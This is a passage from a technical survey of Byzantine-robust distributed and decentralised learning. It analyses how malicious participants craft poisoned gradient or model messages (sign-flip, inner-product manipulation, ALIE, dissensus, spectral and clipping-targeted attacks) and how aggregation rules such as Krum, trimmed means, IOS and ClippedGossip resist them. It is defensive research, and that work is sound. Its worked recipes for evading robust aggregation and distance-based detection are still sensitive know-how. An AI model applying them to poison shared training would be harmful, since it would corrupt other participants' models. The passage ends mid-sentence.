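A sign-flip attacker sends a gradient with its sign reversed, usually enlarged, but papers differ in whose gradient they use. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026), each attacker computes the gradient on its own data and sends −1 times the result. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, use −5 times the attacker's own gradient. They call this attack "omniscient", although the formula uses no information from other participants. Their separate "bit-flip" attack multiplies the first ten coordinates by −10. In Dezhboro and colleagues' experiments, attackers send a negated and enlarged honest mean, which requires knowing the honest messages.

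The two versions are nearly the same if all agents have similar data. With unequal data, an attacker that negates its own gradient can help the honest agents. Take the two honest agents from the first section, with losses ½x² and (3/2)(x − 4)². At x = 2 their gradients are 2 and −6, so the honest mean is −2. A Byzantine agent with the first agent's data has gradient 2 and sends −2, which equals the honest mean. With a factor of 5 it sends −10, and the average of the three messages is −4.67, which still has the same sign as the honest mean. An attacker with the second agent's data would send 6 even without scaling, and this would turn the average positive.

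In their theory and synthetic tests, Wang and colleagues assume that all machines draw their data from one distribution, so their sign-flip attack comes close to negating the honest mean. Ruan and colleagues test the attack on machines with very different data, where some of the flipped gradients may do little harm.

### Inner-product manipulation

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, who found a gap in the guarantees of early robust rules. Those guarantees limit the distance between the combined gradient u and the honest mean. But a small step against u changes the loss by about

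−α⟨∇F(x), u⟩,

so the loss falls only if the inner product is positive. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks, while the noise in the honest gradients does not. The combined gradient can then be within the permitted distance and still point the wrong way.

To exploit this, every attacker sends −εh̄ for some positive ε. The plain average of all m messages becomes

((m − a) − aε)/m · h̄,

which points the wrong way when ε > (m − a)/a. For five messages the threshold is 4 with one attacker and 1.5 with two. If the weights are unequal, the Byzantine weight ω decides, and the threshold is (1 − ω)/ω. An attacker with weight 1/3 therefore needs ε above 2.

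Below the threshold, a plain average keeps the right direction but gets shorter. With ε = 0.1 and one attacker among five, the average is 78% of the honest mean, which has the same effect as a smaller step size. A small ε is therefore a weak attack on a plain average, but it can defeat some robust rules.

The first is the median. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest gradients −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers that send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Smaller values would also work. With ε = 0.5, both attackers would send −0.05, and the median would be −0.05. If both sent 0, the median would be 0 and training would stop. A single attacker among five would find it harder, because the median is negative only if at least two of the four honest gradients are already negative.

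Xie and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case in which there is one fewer attacker than honest machines. If the attackers all send very low values in a coordinate, the median there is the smallest honest value. When the true gradient is positive but below σ/√(m − a − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients in that coordinate, the median's expected value is negative. With 12 attackers among 25 machines, the threshold is 0.29σ, and the gradient eventually falls below it as training approaches a minimum. The theorem suggests a large ε, but in their image-classification tests with the same numbers of machines and attackers, the median failed at ε = 0.1 as well as at 10, and made no progress at ε = 0.

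Krum can fail because it selects the single message with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, and identical false messages are at distance zero from one another. In another example by Xie and colleagues, six honest gradients are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1, so ε is about 0.46. Krum adds up each message's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The total is 0.0244 for a false message and 0.0304 for the best honest one, so Krum selects −0.1. If ε were 5, the attackers would send −1.08, their total would rise to about 2.4, and Krum would select the honest value 0.14.

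A small ε therefore makes the attack on Krum stronger. In tests with 11 attackers among 25 machines, Krum failed at small ε, including ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. Xie and colleagues say this explains why Krum survived a similar attack in its designers' tests, which scaled the opposite vector to a large length. The theorem behind the attack requires more than 884 honest machines at ε = 0.1, but the attack worked in tests with 14. All these results come from a server setup in which nearly half the machines were attackers, so they do not show that the same ε would work in a network where one machine in five is an attacker.

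Sign-flip by the honest mean and IPM both send a negative multiple of h̄ and differ only in the size of the multiple. Dezhboro and colleagues describe their sign-flip as a high-magnitude attack and their IPM as one that causes slow divergence, which suggests that sign-flip uses the larger factor, but they give neither factor in their description of the experiments. A defence that clips incoming messages narrows the difference further. If the receiver is at the honest mean, any two factors large enough to trigger clipping produce the same clipped message.

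### A Little Is Enough

Stealth attacks keep their changes small so that their messages look normal. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, observed that earlier defences were designed for attackers who make large changes and know everyone's data. They showed that an attacker without that knowledge could defeat those defences with small changes, and could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

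Their attack, ALIE, works on each coordinate separately. In the form that Schroth and colleagues use for networks, every attacker sends

μ − zσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest messages in that coordinate. The multiplier z is as large as it can be while enough honest messages are still more extreme than the false one.

To find z, suppose the attackers want the median to land on their value or below it. More than half of all messages must then be at least that low. The attackers supply a of them and need

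s = ⌊m/2 + 1⌋ − a

honest messages to supply the rest, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the share of them below μ − zσ is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The attackers therefore need (m − a)(1 − Φ(z)) to be at least s, and the largest z that achieves this is

z = Φ⁻¹((m − a − s)/(m − a)).

| Messages m | Byzantine a | Honest messages needed s | Φ(z) | z |
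|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 9/16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.43 |

The first row treats the 20 agents as if they all reported to one server. The other two rows calculate z for one agent's neighbourhood, as Schroth and colleagues do. For an honest agent with one Byzantine neighbour, z = 0, so the attacker sends it the honest mean and does no harm. For an agent with two, z = 0.43. If the attackers use the global value of 0.16 everywhere, a lone attacker in a neighbourhood deviates more than the rule allows, because it can expect only 1.75 honest messages beyond its own and needs 2. Two attackers in the same neighbourhood deviate less than the rule allows.

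Researchers who report "ALIE" results on a sparse network should therefore state which calculation they used. Dezhboro and colleagues give no value of z. With local calibration, only about a sixth of the honest agents in a randomly arranged network like theirs would receive a harmful message in a given round, apart from the few with three or more Byzantine neighbours. The formula sets no limit for those few because the attackers already have a majority.

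Even a multiplier of 0.16 matters over many rounds, because the shift always points the same way while fresh noise points in a new direction every round. In the plain average of 20 messages, the multiplier shifts each coordinate by only 0.03σ per round, while the random error of the mean of 16 honest messages is 0.25σ. If σ stays the same, the accumulated shift overtakes the accumulated noise after about 60 rounds. A median is worse for the defender, since it can move by the full 0.16σ.

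The false messages are also hard to detect by distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest messages vary independently with standard deviation σ in each parameter. A typical honest message is then about 1,000σ from the honest mean, and two honest messages are about 1,414σ apart. The ALIE message with z = 0.16 is about 160σ from the mean and about 1,012σ from a typical honest message, so honest agents are closer to the attacker than to one another. This is probably why the trust score in Dezhboro and colleagues' method kept links to ALIE attackers more often than it kept links between honest agents.

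The attackers need to know μ and σ, but they can estimate both from their own data if all agents have similar data. Otherwise, they would have to observe the honest messages.

Ruan and colleagues use an attack with the same name but a different formula. Instead of one standard deviation per coordinate, they calculate a single number for the whole vector:

σ = √(Σ ‖gᵢ − μ‖²), summed over the honest machines.

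The attackers do not divide by the number of machines. They then try −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 as multiples of σ, and send μ plus the multiple that moves the combined result furthest from the honest mean. To do this they must know the defence, which the standard formula does not require.

The size of the attack is also different. Their handwritten-digit experiment has 13 honest machines and a network of about 159,000 parameters. If every parameter varies equally and the attackers add the number to every coordinate, as the formula says, even the smallest multiple moves each coordinate by about 700 of its own standard deviations. The standard formula would give 0.29 for the same numbers of honest and Byzantine machines. The code may differ from the formula. If it follows the formula, a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values in each coordinate, would discard all these messages, and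 the search over multiples would only affect which honest values it discards with them.

### Mimic, dissensus and spectral attacks

A mimic attacker sends an exact copy of an honest message. Suppose three honest agents prefer the values 0, 2 and 4, whose mean is 2, and two attackers both copy the agent that prefers 4. The average of the five values is 2.8 and the median is 4. Testing each message on its own cannot reveal the attack, because an honest agent sent the same message. The attack relies on heterogeneity and has no effect if all honest messages are the same.

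Schroth and colleagues describe two versions of the copying attack. In one, the attacker copies an honest agent to bias the result towards that agent. In the other, it sends each victim's own value back, which can slow agreement without favouring anyone's data. Suppose agent 3 does this in the triangle from the previous section, where agents 1 and 2 hold 0 and 6. With equal weights, agent 1 moves to 2 and agent 2 to 4, instead of both moving to 3.

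The dissensus attack aims to stop agreement altogether. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) introduced it in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. The attacker works out how far honest neighbours would pull agent i, and sends a message that pulls it the other way:

xᵢ − ε Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)/ωᵢ, summed over i's honest neighbours,

where ωᵢ is the Byzantine weight at agent i. At ε = 1 the two pulls cancel and an agent that uses a plain average stays where it is. In the triangle, agent 3 sends −6 to agent 1 and 12 to agent 2. Agent 1 averages 0, 6 and −6 and stays at 0, while agent 2 stays at 6. At ε = 2 the attacker sends −12 and 18, and the honest agents move to −2 and 8.

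The attacker must know the weights and the models of its victims' honest neighbours, and be able to send different messages to different agents. The honest agents must also disagree, since the formula returns xᵢ when they agree. In training, differences between the agents' data create new disagreement every round. In the triangle, the average of the honest values remains 3, so an experiment that evaluates only the honest agents' average model could miss the attack.

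Dissensus responds to each agent's immediate neighbours, which may not be where the network is weakest. Gaucher and colleagues therefore proposed a spectral attack, which uses the eigenvector v that belongs to μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. This eigenvector describes the disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. The attacker sends agent i

xᵢ + c vᵢ Σₖ vₖxₖ, summed over all honest agents,

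where c sets the size of the push.

In the previous section's example, one group of five nodes holds 0 and the other holds 4. The eigenvector's entries are all negative for the first group and all positive for the second, so the spectral attack pushes the groups apart.

Suppose one agent in the first group holds 1. Its four neighbours in that group each pull it down by 1 and its one neighbour in the other group pulls it up by 3, for a net pull of −1 if all links count equally. Dissensus opposes this pull and pushes the agent up, towards the other group. The spectral attack does not respond to the small difference within the group and pushes the agent down by 1.9c. It therefore sustains the disagreement between the groups, which matters most, but the attacker must know the whole honest network and every honest model. The spectral attack would gain little in a fully connected network with equal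 weights, where no pattern of disagreement lasts longer than another.

### Fitting the message to the defence

Schroth and colleagues replace guesswork about the size of a message with a calculation. They use the sensitivity curve, a tool from robust statistics that shows how far false messages move the result of an aggregation rule:

m × (result with the false messages − result without them).

Sensitivity-curve maximisation chooses the false message that maximises the absolute value of the sensitivity curve, which measures how much adding one message changes the aggregation rule's output. The attacker needs to know the honest messages, the rule and its settings.

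A small example shows why the best message depends so much on the rule. An agent holds 2, its three honest neighbours hold 0, 1 and 3, and one attacker adds a fifth value. The honest mean is 1.5. The trimmed mean in the table discards one value at each end, and the last rule discards the neighbour farthest from the average of all five:

| False value | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Discard the farthest |
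|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 3.9 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 21.20 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Against the plain average, the attacker should send the largest value it can. Against the trimmed mean, any value of 3 or more works equally well. The last rule is immune to large values, but if the false value is just below 4, the rule discards the honest 0 instead, and its error is then about twice that of the plain average. A test that used only large false values would miss this error.

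An attack's effect over many rounds depends on the direction of each push as well as its size. In a model with many parameters, 100 equal pushes in random directions move the model only about ten times as far as one push, while 100 in the same direction move it 100 times as far. Schroth and colleagues therefore add a version of the attack that also rewards agreement with the previous round's direction, and a simpler one that maximises the current push while keeping it nearly parallel to the last.

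They call the result an optimal attack, but it is optimal only when the attackers all send the same message and the damage is measured by distance from the undisturbed result, which need not match the increase in the loss. The aligned version uses information from only one round back.

A related attack targets self-centred clipping, which pulls each incoming message to within a clipping radius τ of the receiver's own model. Let Δ be the direction from the receiver's model to the mean of its honest neighbourhood. The attacker sends the receiver's model plus a vector of length γ at a chosen angle to Δ. Schroth and colleagues report a recommended angle of 90 degrees and γ = 1, for τ = 0.1 and τ = 1. At 90 degrees, the added vector has zero inner product with Δ, so a test that only checks for messages opposing the honest direction would not catch it. The attacker finds this perpendicular direction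 by removing the part of the all-ones vector that is parallel to Δ, so in a large model the direction changes little between rounds.

A push at 180 degrees with γ at least τ has the greatest possible effect on a clipping agent in a single round. If the agent weights its neighbours equally, the push points in the dissensus direction and has a fixed length. But Δ fluctuates with the honest updates, so successive pushes may partly cancel.

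### From gradients to models and trackers

In a network with gradient tracking, a phrase like "sign-flip with a factor of 5" does not say what the attacker sends. Return to the two losses above, with all honest agents at model 2, trackers equal to the average gradient of −2, and α = 1/6. The attacker has at least three options:

- It can negate the model and send −10.
- It can take a false gradient step, 2 + 5α × (−2), and send 0.33 as its model.
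- It can negate the tracker and send 10 in the tracker channel.

If an agent gave this message a weight of 1/5, its average model would fall from 2 to −0.4 in the first case and to 1.67 in the second. In the third, its average tracker would change from −2 to 0.4.

Schroth and colleagues describe a sign-flip attack that negates the model, and they note that sign-flipping was originally meant for gradients. The difference matters because a negated gradient points uphill, while a negated model points towards whatever lies on the other side of zero. If the best model were zero, the attack would fade as training succeeded. In Dezhboro and colleagues' experiments, all honest agents start at zero, so negated models would have no effect in the first round. In describing the sign-flip, they do not specify whether the attackers negate the mean model, the mean tracker or both.

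Trackers estimate the average gradient, so attacks designed for gradients apply most naturally to them. The attacks' thresholds do not carry over, because agents reuse trackers from one round to the next. Suppose all honest agents have the loss (x − 3)², start at 0 with α = 1/6, and average five messages, one of them from an IPM attacker with ε = 0.5. If they shared fresh gradients every round, the attack would shorten each step to 70% of its normal length, and the agents would still reach 3.

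If the attacker corrupts trackers instead, the agents lose 30% of the old tracker in every round, on top of the normal change in their gradients. With y for their common tracker, the update is

y(t+1) = 0.7y(t) + g(t+1) − g(t) = (0.7 − 2α) y(t),

since the gradient changes by −2αy(t) when the model moves by −αy(t). The tracker shrinks to zero too early. Adding up all the steps shows that the agents stop at 3 × 2α/(0.3 + 2α), or about 1.58, roughly half way to the right answer. An ε far below the reversal threshold of 4 is enough to ruin the result.

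ALIE depends on how much the honest messages vary, which differs between the model and tracker channels. If the honest models start out identical, the attacker cannot deviate from them in the first round, and can deviate only slightly later on if they stay close together. Dezhboro and colleagues show that trackers continue to vary as long as the gradients are noisy, so the attacker can keep deviating for longer in that channel.

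An attacker that targets both the model and tracker channels should use opposite signs in the two. Sending μ − zσ in the model channel pushes a neighbour's parameters down, but sending it in the tracker channel pushes them up, because agents subtract their trackers. If the attacker used the same formula in both, the two effects would partly cancel.

If a dissensus attack exactly cancels the mixing of trackers at every honest agent in every round, each tracker changes only with its agent's own gradient. Since the tracker started equal to that gradient, it stays equal to it. The method then reduces to decentralised SGD, including the bias from unequal data that tracking was supposed to remove. The average tracker still equals the average gradient, so the tracking drift is zero, and a defence that monitored only the drift would not detect the attack.

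The table compares the attacks in their usual forms; "easy" and "hard" refer to detection by distance from the honest messages.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Size | Direction | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip, own gradient | Own data | 1 to 5 times the gradient | Against the attacker's own gradient | Easier with a large factor, harder with unequal data |
| Sign-flip, honest mean | Honest messages | Usually a large multiple of the mean | Against the honest mean | Easy |
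| IPM with small ε | Honest messages | A small multiple of the mean | Against the honest mean | Hard near a minimum, where the mean is small |
| ALIE, standard formula | Honest mean and spread, possibly estimated | A fraction of a standard deviation per coordinate | The same sign in every coordinate | Hard |
| Mimic | One honest message | Within the honest range | Towards the copied agent | Impossible from a single message |
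| Dissensus | Weights and nearby honest models | Grows with disagreement and shrinks with Byzantine weight | Against the pull of honest neighbours | Easy if the Byzantine weight is small and the agents disagree |
| Spectral | The whole honest network and all its models | Adjustable | Along the slowest disagreement to disappear | Depends on the chosen size |
| Sideways push against clipping | Honest models and the clipping radius | About the clipping radius or more | At right angles to the honest pull | Hard for a test of direction |
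| Sensitivity-curve maximisation | Honest messages and the exact rule | Whatever moves the rule most | Free, but steady over time in the aligned versions | Hard if the rule rejects distant messages |

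## Why does robust aggregation behave differently on a network than at a server?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with a combination that limits the influence of outlying messages. Most of these rules come from systems with a server, which collects every gradient, combines them once and sends everyone the same new model. On a network, each agent applies the rule to its own neighbours' models, so agents can get different results from the same rule, and each result feeds into the next round.

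### Four rules and a common measure

Let m be the number of messages that a server or an agent combines, of which at most b are Byzantine.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance Σⱼ ‖z − xⱼ‖ to the messages.
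- Krum adds up each message's squared distances to its m − b − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the message with the smallest total.

Aggregation rules can disagree even when every message is honest. Suppose the messages are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean and the geometric median are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values are zero in every coordinate. Krum returns one of the three messages.

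Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare such rules with a single number. Their criterion is (f, κ)-robustness, where f is the number of Byzantine machines, written b here, and κ is unrelated to the condition number. A rule meets the criterion if, for any n messages and any set S of n − b of them,

‖result − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S),

where x̄_S is the mean of S. The condition covers every set S because the server does not know which one is honest.

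No rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). Suppose b messages are 1 and the other n − b are 0. If the honest machines are those that sent 0, their messages have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest machines could also be the b that sent 1 and n − 2b of those that sent 0. Their messages would then have mean b/(n − b) and variance b(n − 2b)/(n − b)², so returning 0 would give a squared error of b/(n − 2b) times the variance.

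Allouah and colleagues derive the following values of κ. The formulas leave out numerical constants, except in the last row.

| Rule | κ | 20 machines, 4 Byzantine | 20 machines, 1 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | b/(n − 2b) × (1 + b/(n − 2b)) | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 1 + b/(n − 2b) | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + b/(n − 2b))² | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| Geometric median | (1 + b/(n − 2b))² | 1.78 | 1.11 |
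| Lower limit for any rule | b/(n − 2b) | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Only the trimmed mean's κ goes to zero as the number of attackers goes to zero. The other three rules can give outputs far from the mean even when nobody is attacking, as the median did in the example above. Allouah and colleagues reduce this error by first replacing each message with the average of its n − b nearest messages, counting itself. After this step, which they call nearest neighbor mixing, the other rules also have a κ of order b/n.

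At a server, κ determines the final error directly. For smooth losses, exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the best model found satisfies

‖∇f_H(x)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L(f_H(x₀) − f*)/T,

where x₀ is the starting model, f* is the lowest value of f_H, and ζ² is the limit on heterogeneity from the section on threat models. The second term vanishes with training. The first is zero if all honest machines have the same data, whatever the value of κ. A server can thus use even a crude rule safely when data are equal and gradients exact.

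### Two failures without an attacker

Four honest agents on a ring hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, and each takes the median of its own value and its two neighbours' values. The agent with 4 receives two zeros and moves to 0. Each of its neighbours receives one 4 and one 0, and stays at 0. After one round all four agents agree on 0, although the mean of their initial values is 1 and there was no attack.

A server taking the median of the same four numbers would also get 0. But a server usually combines gradients, so the mistake affects one update to the shared model. The agents on the ring combine models, so the median erased everything the fourth agent had learned from its data.

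The other failure is the deadlock described in the section on threat models for two groups of five agents. It also occurs on this ring if the agents hold 0, 0, 4 and 4 in order, because each agent's median is the value it already holds. It cannot happen at a server, which would compute one median and send it to every agent.

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, show that training does not break such a deadlock. In their example, three agents hold the value z₁ and three hold z₂. Each agent takes the median of three copies of its own group's value and two of the other group's, so the median equals the value it already holds. Each agent's loss is also lowest at that value, so its gradient is zero and nothing changes in any later round. Averaging the median with the agent's own value does not help, since the two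 are equal.

Agents can also disagree when their data come from the same distribution. He and colleagues, who introduced the dissensus attack, trained image classifiers on two groups of ten agents, tightly linked within each group but joined by a single edge, with no attackers and the same data distribution everywhere. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the average model within each group was over 80% accurate, but the average of all the models was below 30% because the groups had settled on different models. A small κ is therefore not enough on a network, where the agents must also keep their models close to one another.

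### BRIDGE and the weights that trimming creates

Trimmed means were among the first rules researchers adapted to networks. In BRIDGE, by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2022), each agent discards the b largest and b smallest values it receives from its neighbours in each coordinate and averages the rest with its own value. It then takes a gradient step. Each agent needs more than 2b neighbours. On a ring with b = 1, an agent would discard both its neighbours' values and train alone.

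The rule works because a false value can survive trimming only if it lies between honest ones. Suppose an agent holds 2, its honest neighbours hold 0, 1 and 3, and an attacker sends 2.5. The agent discards 0 and 3 and averages 2, 1 and 2.5. The false 2.5 equals 1/6 × 0 + 5/6 × 3, so the result is the same as a weighted average of honest values only:

1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/18 × 0 + 5/18 × 3 = 1.83.

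The attacker cannot pull the agent outside the honest range, but it can choose how much weight each honest value gets. If it sent 0.3 instead, the agent would again discard 0 and 3, but the neighbour with 0 would now have an effective weight of 0.3 and the neighbour with 3 only 0.03. The weights in each row still sum to one, while those in each column generally do not, and the weights can change in every round and every coordinate.

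This loss of double stochasticity limits what BRIDGE can guarantee. Fang and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses and for some non-convex ones, assuming that all agents draw their data from one distribution. Every weighted average of the honest losses then has nearly the same minimiser, and the remaining error shrinks as the agents get more data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Su and Vaidya showing that, when agents' data distributions differ, a trimmed-mean method converges only to a region determined by weighted combinations of the honest losses. He and colleagues also object that such proofs require the honest network to stay connected even after losing b more edges.

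### What makes a rule suitable for a network?

Wu and colleagues extend the idea of effective weights to any rule. They compare each honest agent's result with an average that it could have computed if it had known who was honest:

x̄ᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over agent i and its honest neighbours.

The weights vᵢⱼ form the virtual mixing matrix V. It covers only the N = n − b honest agents, and each of its rows sums to one. No agent ever computes with V; it serves only as a reference for the analysis. A rule has contraction constant ρ if, whatever the attackers send,

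‖resultᵢ − x̄ᵢ‖ ≤ ρ × (largest distance from x̄ᵢ to any of the models it averages).

The constant plays a similar role to κ, but for one neighbourhood at a time. The same rule may fit several pairs of V and ρ, and Wu and colleagues leave open which pair is best.

Their first condition is that ρ be small enough for the agents to keep getting closer. Averaging with V removes at least a share λ of the squared disagreement in each round, where

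λ = 1 − ‖(I − 11ᵀ/N)V‖².

The rule's own error can put some disagreement back. Wu and colleagues prove that the agents stay close to one another if

ρ < λ/(8√N),

with a small enough step size.

On the ring of four with weights of 1/3, λ is 8/9 and the limit is 1/18. For the median of three numbers, ρ is 1/2. With the values 0, 0 and 4, for example, the median is 4/3 from the mean and the farthest value is 8/3 from it. The median's ρ is therefore nine times the limit, even with no attackers. For fully connected networks, Wu and colleagues find that the median, the geometric median and Krum fail this condition, while trimmed means and clipping can meet it if there are few attackers.

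The second condition is that V be doubly stochastic. Without it, training can lead to the wrong model even when ρ = 0 and every agent therefore computes its virtual average exactly. In the first section's line of three agents, plain averages led to 27/7 instead of the true mean of 4. If the agents' losses are ½(x − z)² with z = 0, 3 and 9, the best model is 4, but plain averages give the agents long-run weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so training also leads them to 27/7. Shrinking the step size brings the agents closer to 27/7 but does not correct this error.

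Wu and colleagues measure the imbalance as

χ² = (1/N) Σⱼ (sum of column j of V − 1)²,

which is 1/18 for this line. In an experiment on a network with unequal neighbour counts, switching to doubly stochastic weights raised accuracy by about one percentage point with nobody attacking. Other decentralised methods, such as push-sum, correct for unbalanced weights by sending extra information. Wu and colleagues advise against this here, because the extra messages give attackers something else to falsify.

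For smooth losses, the two conditions lead to a final average squared gradient of order

(ρ²N + χ²)(1 + Δ)(σ² + ζ²),

where σ² is the gradient noise and ζ² limits every honest agent's distance from the average gradient, a stricter requirement than a limit on the average distance. The term Δ measures how hard it is to reach agreement:

Δ = 12(1 − s)/s³, with s = λ − 8ρ√N.

In a fully connected network with λ = 1, Δ rises from zero at ρ = 0 to 48 when ρ is half its limit. Unlike the server bound with exact gradients, this bound includes σ², so gradient noise can leave an error even if all agents have the same data. Wu and colleagues suggest using momentum or variance reduction to remove the error caused by noise.

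### Iterative outlier scissor

Iterative outlier scissor (IOS) is the rule that Wu and colleagues designed to meet both conditions. The agents first agree on a doubly stochastic mixing matrix for the whole network, including the Byzantine agents, for example by the Metropolis rule. Agent i also needs an estimate qᵢ of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine. In each round, after a gradient step, it does the following:

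1. It puts its own model and all the models it has received into a trusted set.
2. It computes the weighted average of the trusted set.
3. It discards the model farthest from that average, but never its own.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has discarded qᵢ models.
5. It adopts the weighted average of those that remain.

Recomputing the average after each removal matters because a very large false value can pull the average towards a smaller one, which then escapes removal. Suppose an agent holds 2, its honest neighbours hold 0, 1, 2 and 3, two attackers send 12 and 30, and all weights are equal. The first average is 7.14, and the agent discards 30. The new average is 3.33, so it discards 12 and ends at 1.6, the honest mean. If it had instead discarded the two values farthest from the first average, it would have removed 30 and the honest 0, which is farther from 7.14 than 12 is, and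 ended at 4.

Smaller false values are harder to handle. In the previous section's example, the "discard the farthest" rule was IOS with qᵢ = 1, and a false value of 3.9 moved the agent to 2.48 when the honest mean was 1.5.

Let qᵢ be at least the true number of Byzantine neighbours, and let uᵢ be the sum of the qᵢ largest weights that agent i gives its neighbours. If uᵢ is below 1/3 for every honest agent, Wu and colleagues prove that IOS has a doubly stochastic virtual matrix and

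ρ ≤ max 12uᵢ/(1 − 3uᵢ).

The limit of 1/3 rules out cases like the ring with values 0, 0, 4 and 4. With qᵢ = 1 and weights of 1/3, each agent in that ring would discard its only neighbour with a different value, and IOS would leave every value unchanged, as the median did.

The virtual matrix V adds the weight of an honest agent's Byzantine neighbours to the agent's own weight. IOS instead divides by the remaining weight, which shares the discarded weight among all the trusted models. Suppose honest agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line and hold 0, 3 and 9, and a Byzantine agent is attached to agent 1. All links have a Metropolis weight of 1/3. If agent 1 correctly discards the false message, IOS makes its two remaining weights 1/2 each. The honest agents move to 1.5, 4 and 7, and their mean rises from 4 to 4.17. If agent 1 had kept the discarded weight for itself, they would have moved to 1,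 4 and 7 and the mean would have stayed at 4. Even perfect filtering can therefore shift the mean, and the proof counts this shift as part of ρ. A doubly stochastic V does not mean that IOS preserves the average.

The conditions for the full guarantee are very strict. In a fully connected network with equal weights and one attacker, the bound on ρ falls below λ/(8√N) only with more than about 9,200 honest agents. The earlier figure of about 1% for 100 honest agents corresponds to the limit on ρ itself, 1/80, and omits the factor of 12. The bound is probably much looser than necessary. In the example with the false value of 3.9, it gives ρ ≤ 6, but the actual ratio of error to distance is 0.55. Wu and colleagues' tests had only 10 or 20 honest agents, far too few for the guarantee to cover even one attacker, so their good results support the rule but not the guarantee.

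### Clipping around an agent's own model

A server has no message that it can trust, whereas each honest agent can trust its own model. ClippedGossip, He and colleagues' method, uses that model as a reference point. Agent i computes

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)), with clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) z,

where the x's on the right are the models after the latest gradient step. This self-centred clipping keeps the direction of every difference and shortens those longer than τᵢ. No message is ever discarded.

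Clipping avoids both failures on the ring. With a clipping radius of τ = 1 and weights of 1/3, the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 become 0.33, 0.33, 3.67 and 3.67, so the pairs move closer together. The values 0, 0, 0 and 4 become 0.33, 0, 0.33 and 3.33, whose mean is still 1. The mean stays the same because each link between two honest agents moves them by equal and opposite amounts if their weights and radii are equal. If only the fourth agent used τ = 2 in the second example, the mean would fall to 0.83.

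The clipping radius τ is a compromise, because a small radius limits how far honest messages can move an agent and a large one lets an attacker pull it too far. Suppose an agent at 0 has honest neighbours at 1, 2 and 3 and one attacker that sends −100, each with weight 1/5. If the agent ignored the attacker and added the attacker's weight to its own, it would move to 1.2. With clipping, it moves to 0.4 if τ = 1 and to 0.6 for any τ from 2 to 3. It stays at 0 if τ = 6 and moves to −0.8 if τ = 10.

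A short calculation gives a good radius. Let ω be the agent's Byzantine weight and let

s² = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², summed over its honest neighbours.

(This s is a distance, unrelated to the s in Δ.) Clipping shortens a difference of length d by d − τ, which is never more than d²/(4τ). The honest messages therefore lose at most s²/(4τ) in total, and the attackers push by at most ωτ. The sum of the two is smallest when

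τ = s/(2√ω),

and the agent's error is then at most √ω × s. In the example, the radius would be 1.87 and the error at most 0.75. The radius in He and colleagues' proof is also proportional to s/√ω.

The square root reappears in their guarantee. If γ is the spectral gap of the honest part of the network, with each agent's Byzantine weight added to its own, one round multiplies the average squared disagreement by at most

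(1 − γ + c√ω)²,

where ω is now the largest Byzantine weight of any honest agent and c is a constant. The agents get closer only if γ exceeds c√ω, so ω has to be of order γ² or less. Under this condition, with smooth losses, a connected honest network, symmetric weights and momentum at every agent, He and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to order

ωζ²/γ².

In the limit, gradient noise adds no error, and no error remains if the honest agents have equal data. In a fully connected network, γ = 1 and the error has the same order as the best possible error at a server.

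In a poorly connected network, a Byzantine neighbour's weight can far exceed γ². In He and colleagues' experiments, two groups of ten agents joined by one edge have γ = 0.0154, so γ² is about 0.00024. A single Byzantine neighbour with a typical weight of 1/11 would exceed this several hundred times. Adding one random edge between the groups raises γ to 0.0286 and more than triples γ², which is why He and colleagues recommend adding such edges.

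### The radius that nobody can compute

The sum s² covers only honest neighbours, so an agent would have to know which neighbours are honest to calculate its radius. Wu and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the theoretical thresholds change over time and depend on estimates of the true models, while in practice people set them to constants. IOS needs only the number of Byzantine neighbours, which they consider much easier to estimate.

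He and colleagues offer an adaptive rule as a substitute. An agent ranks its neighbours by distance and keeps the closest ones, up to a total weight of 1 − ω including its own. It then sets

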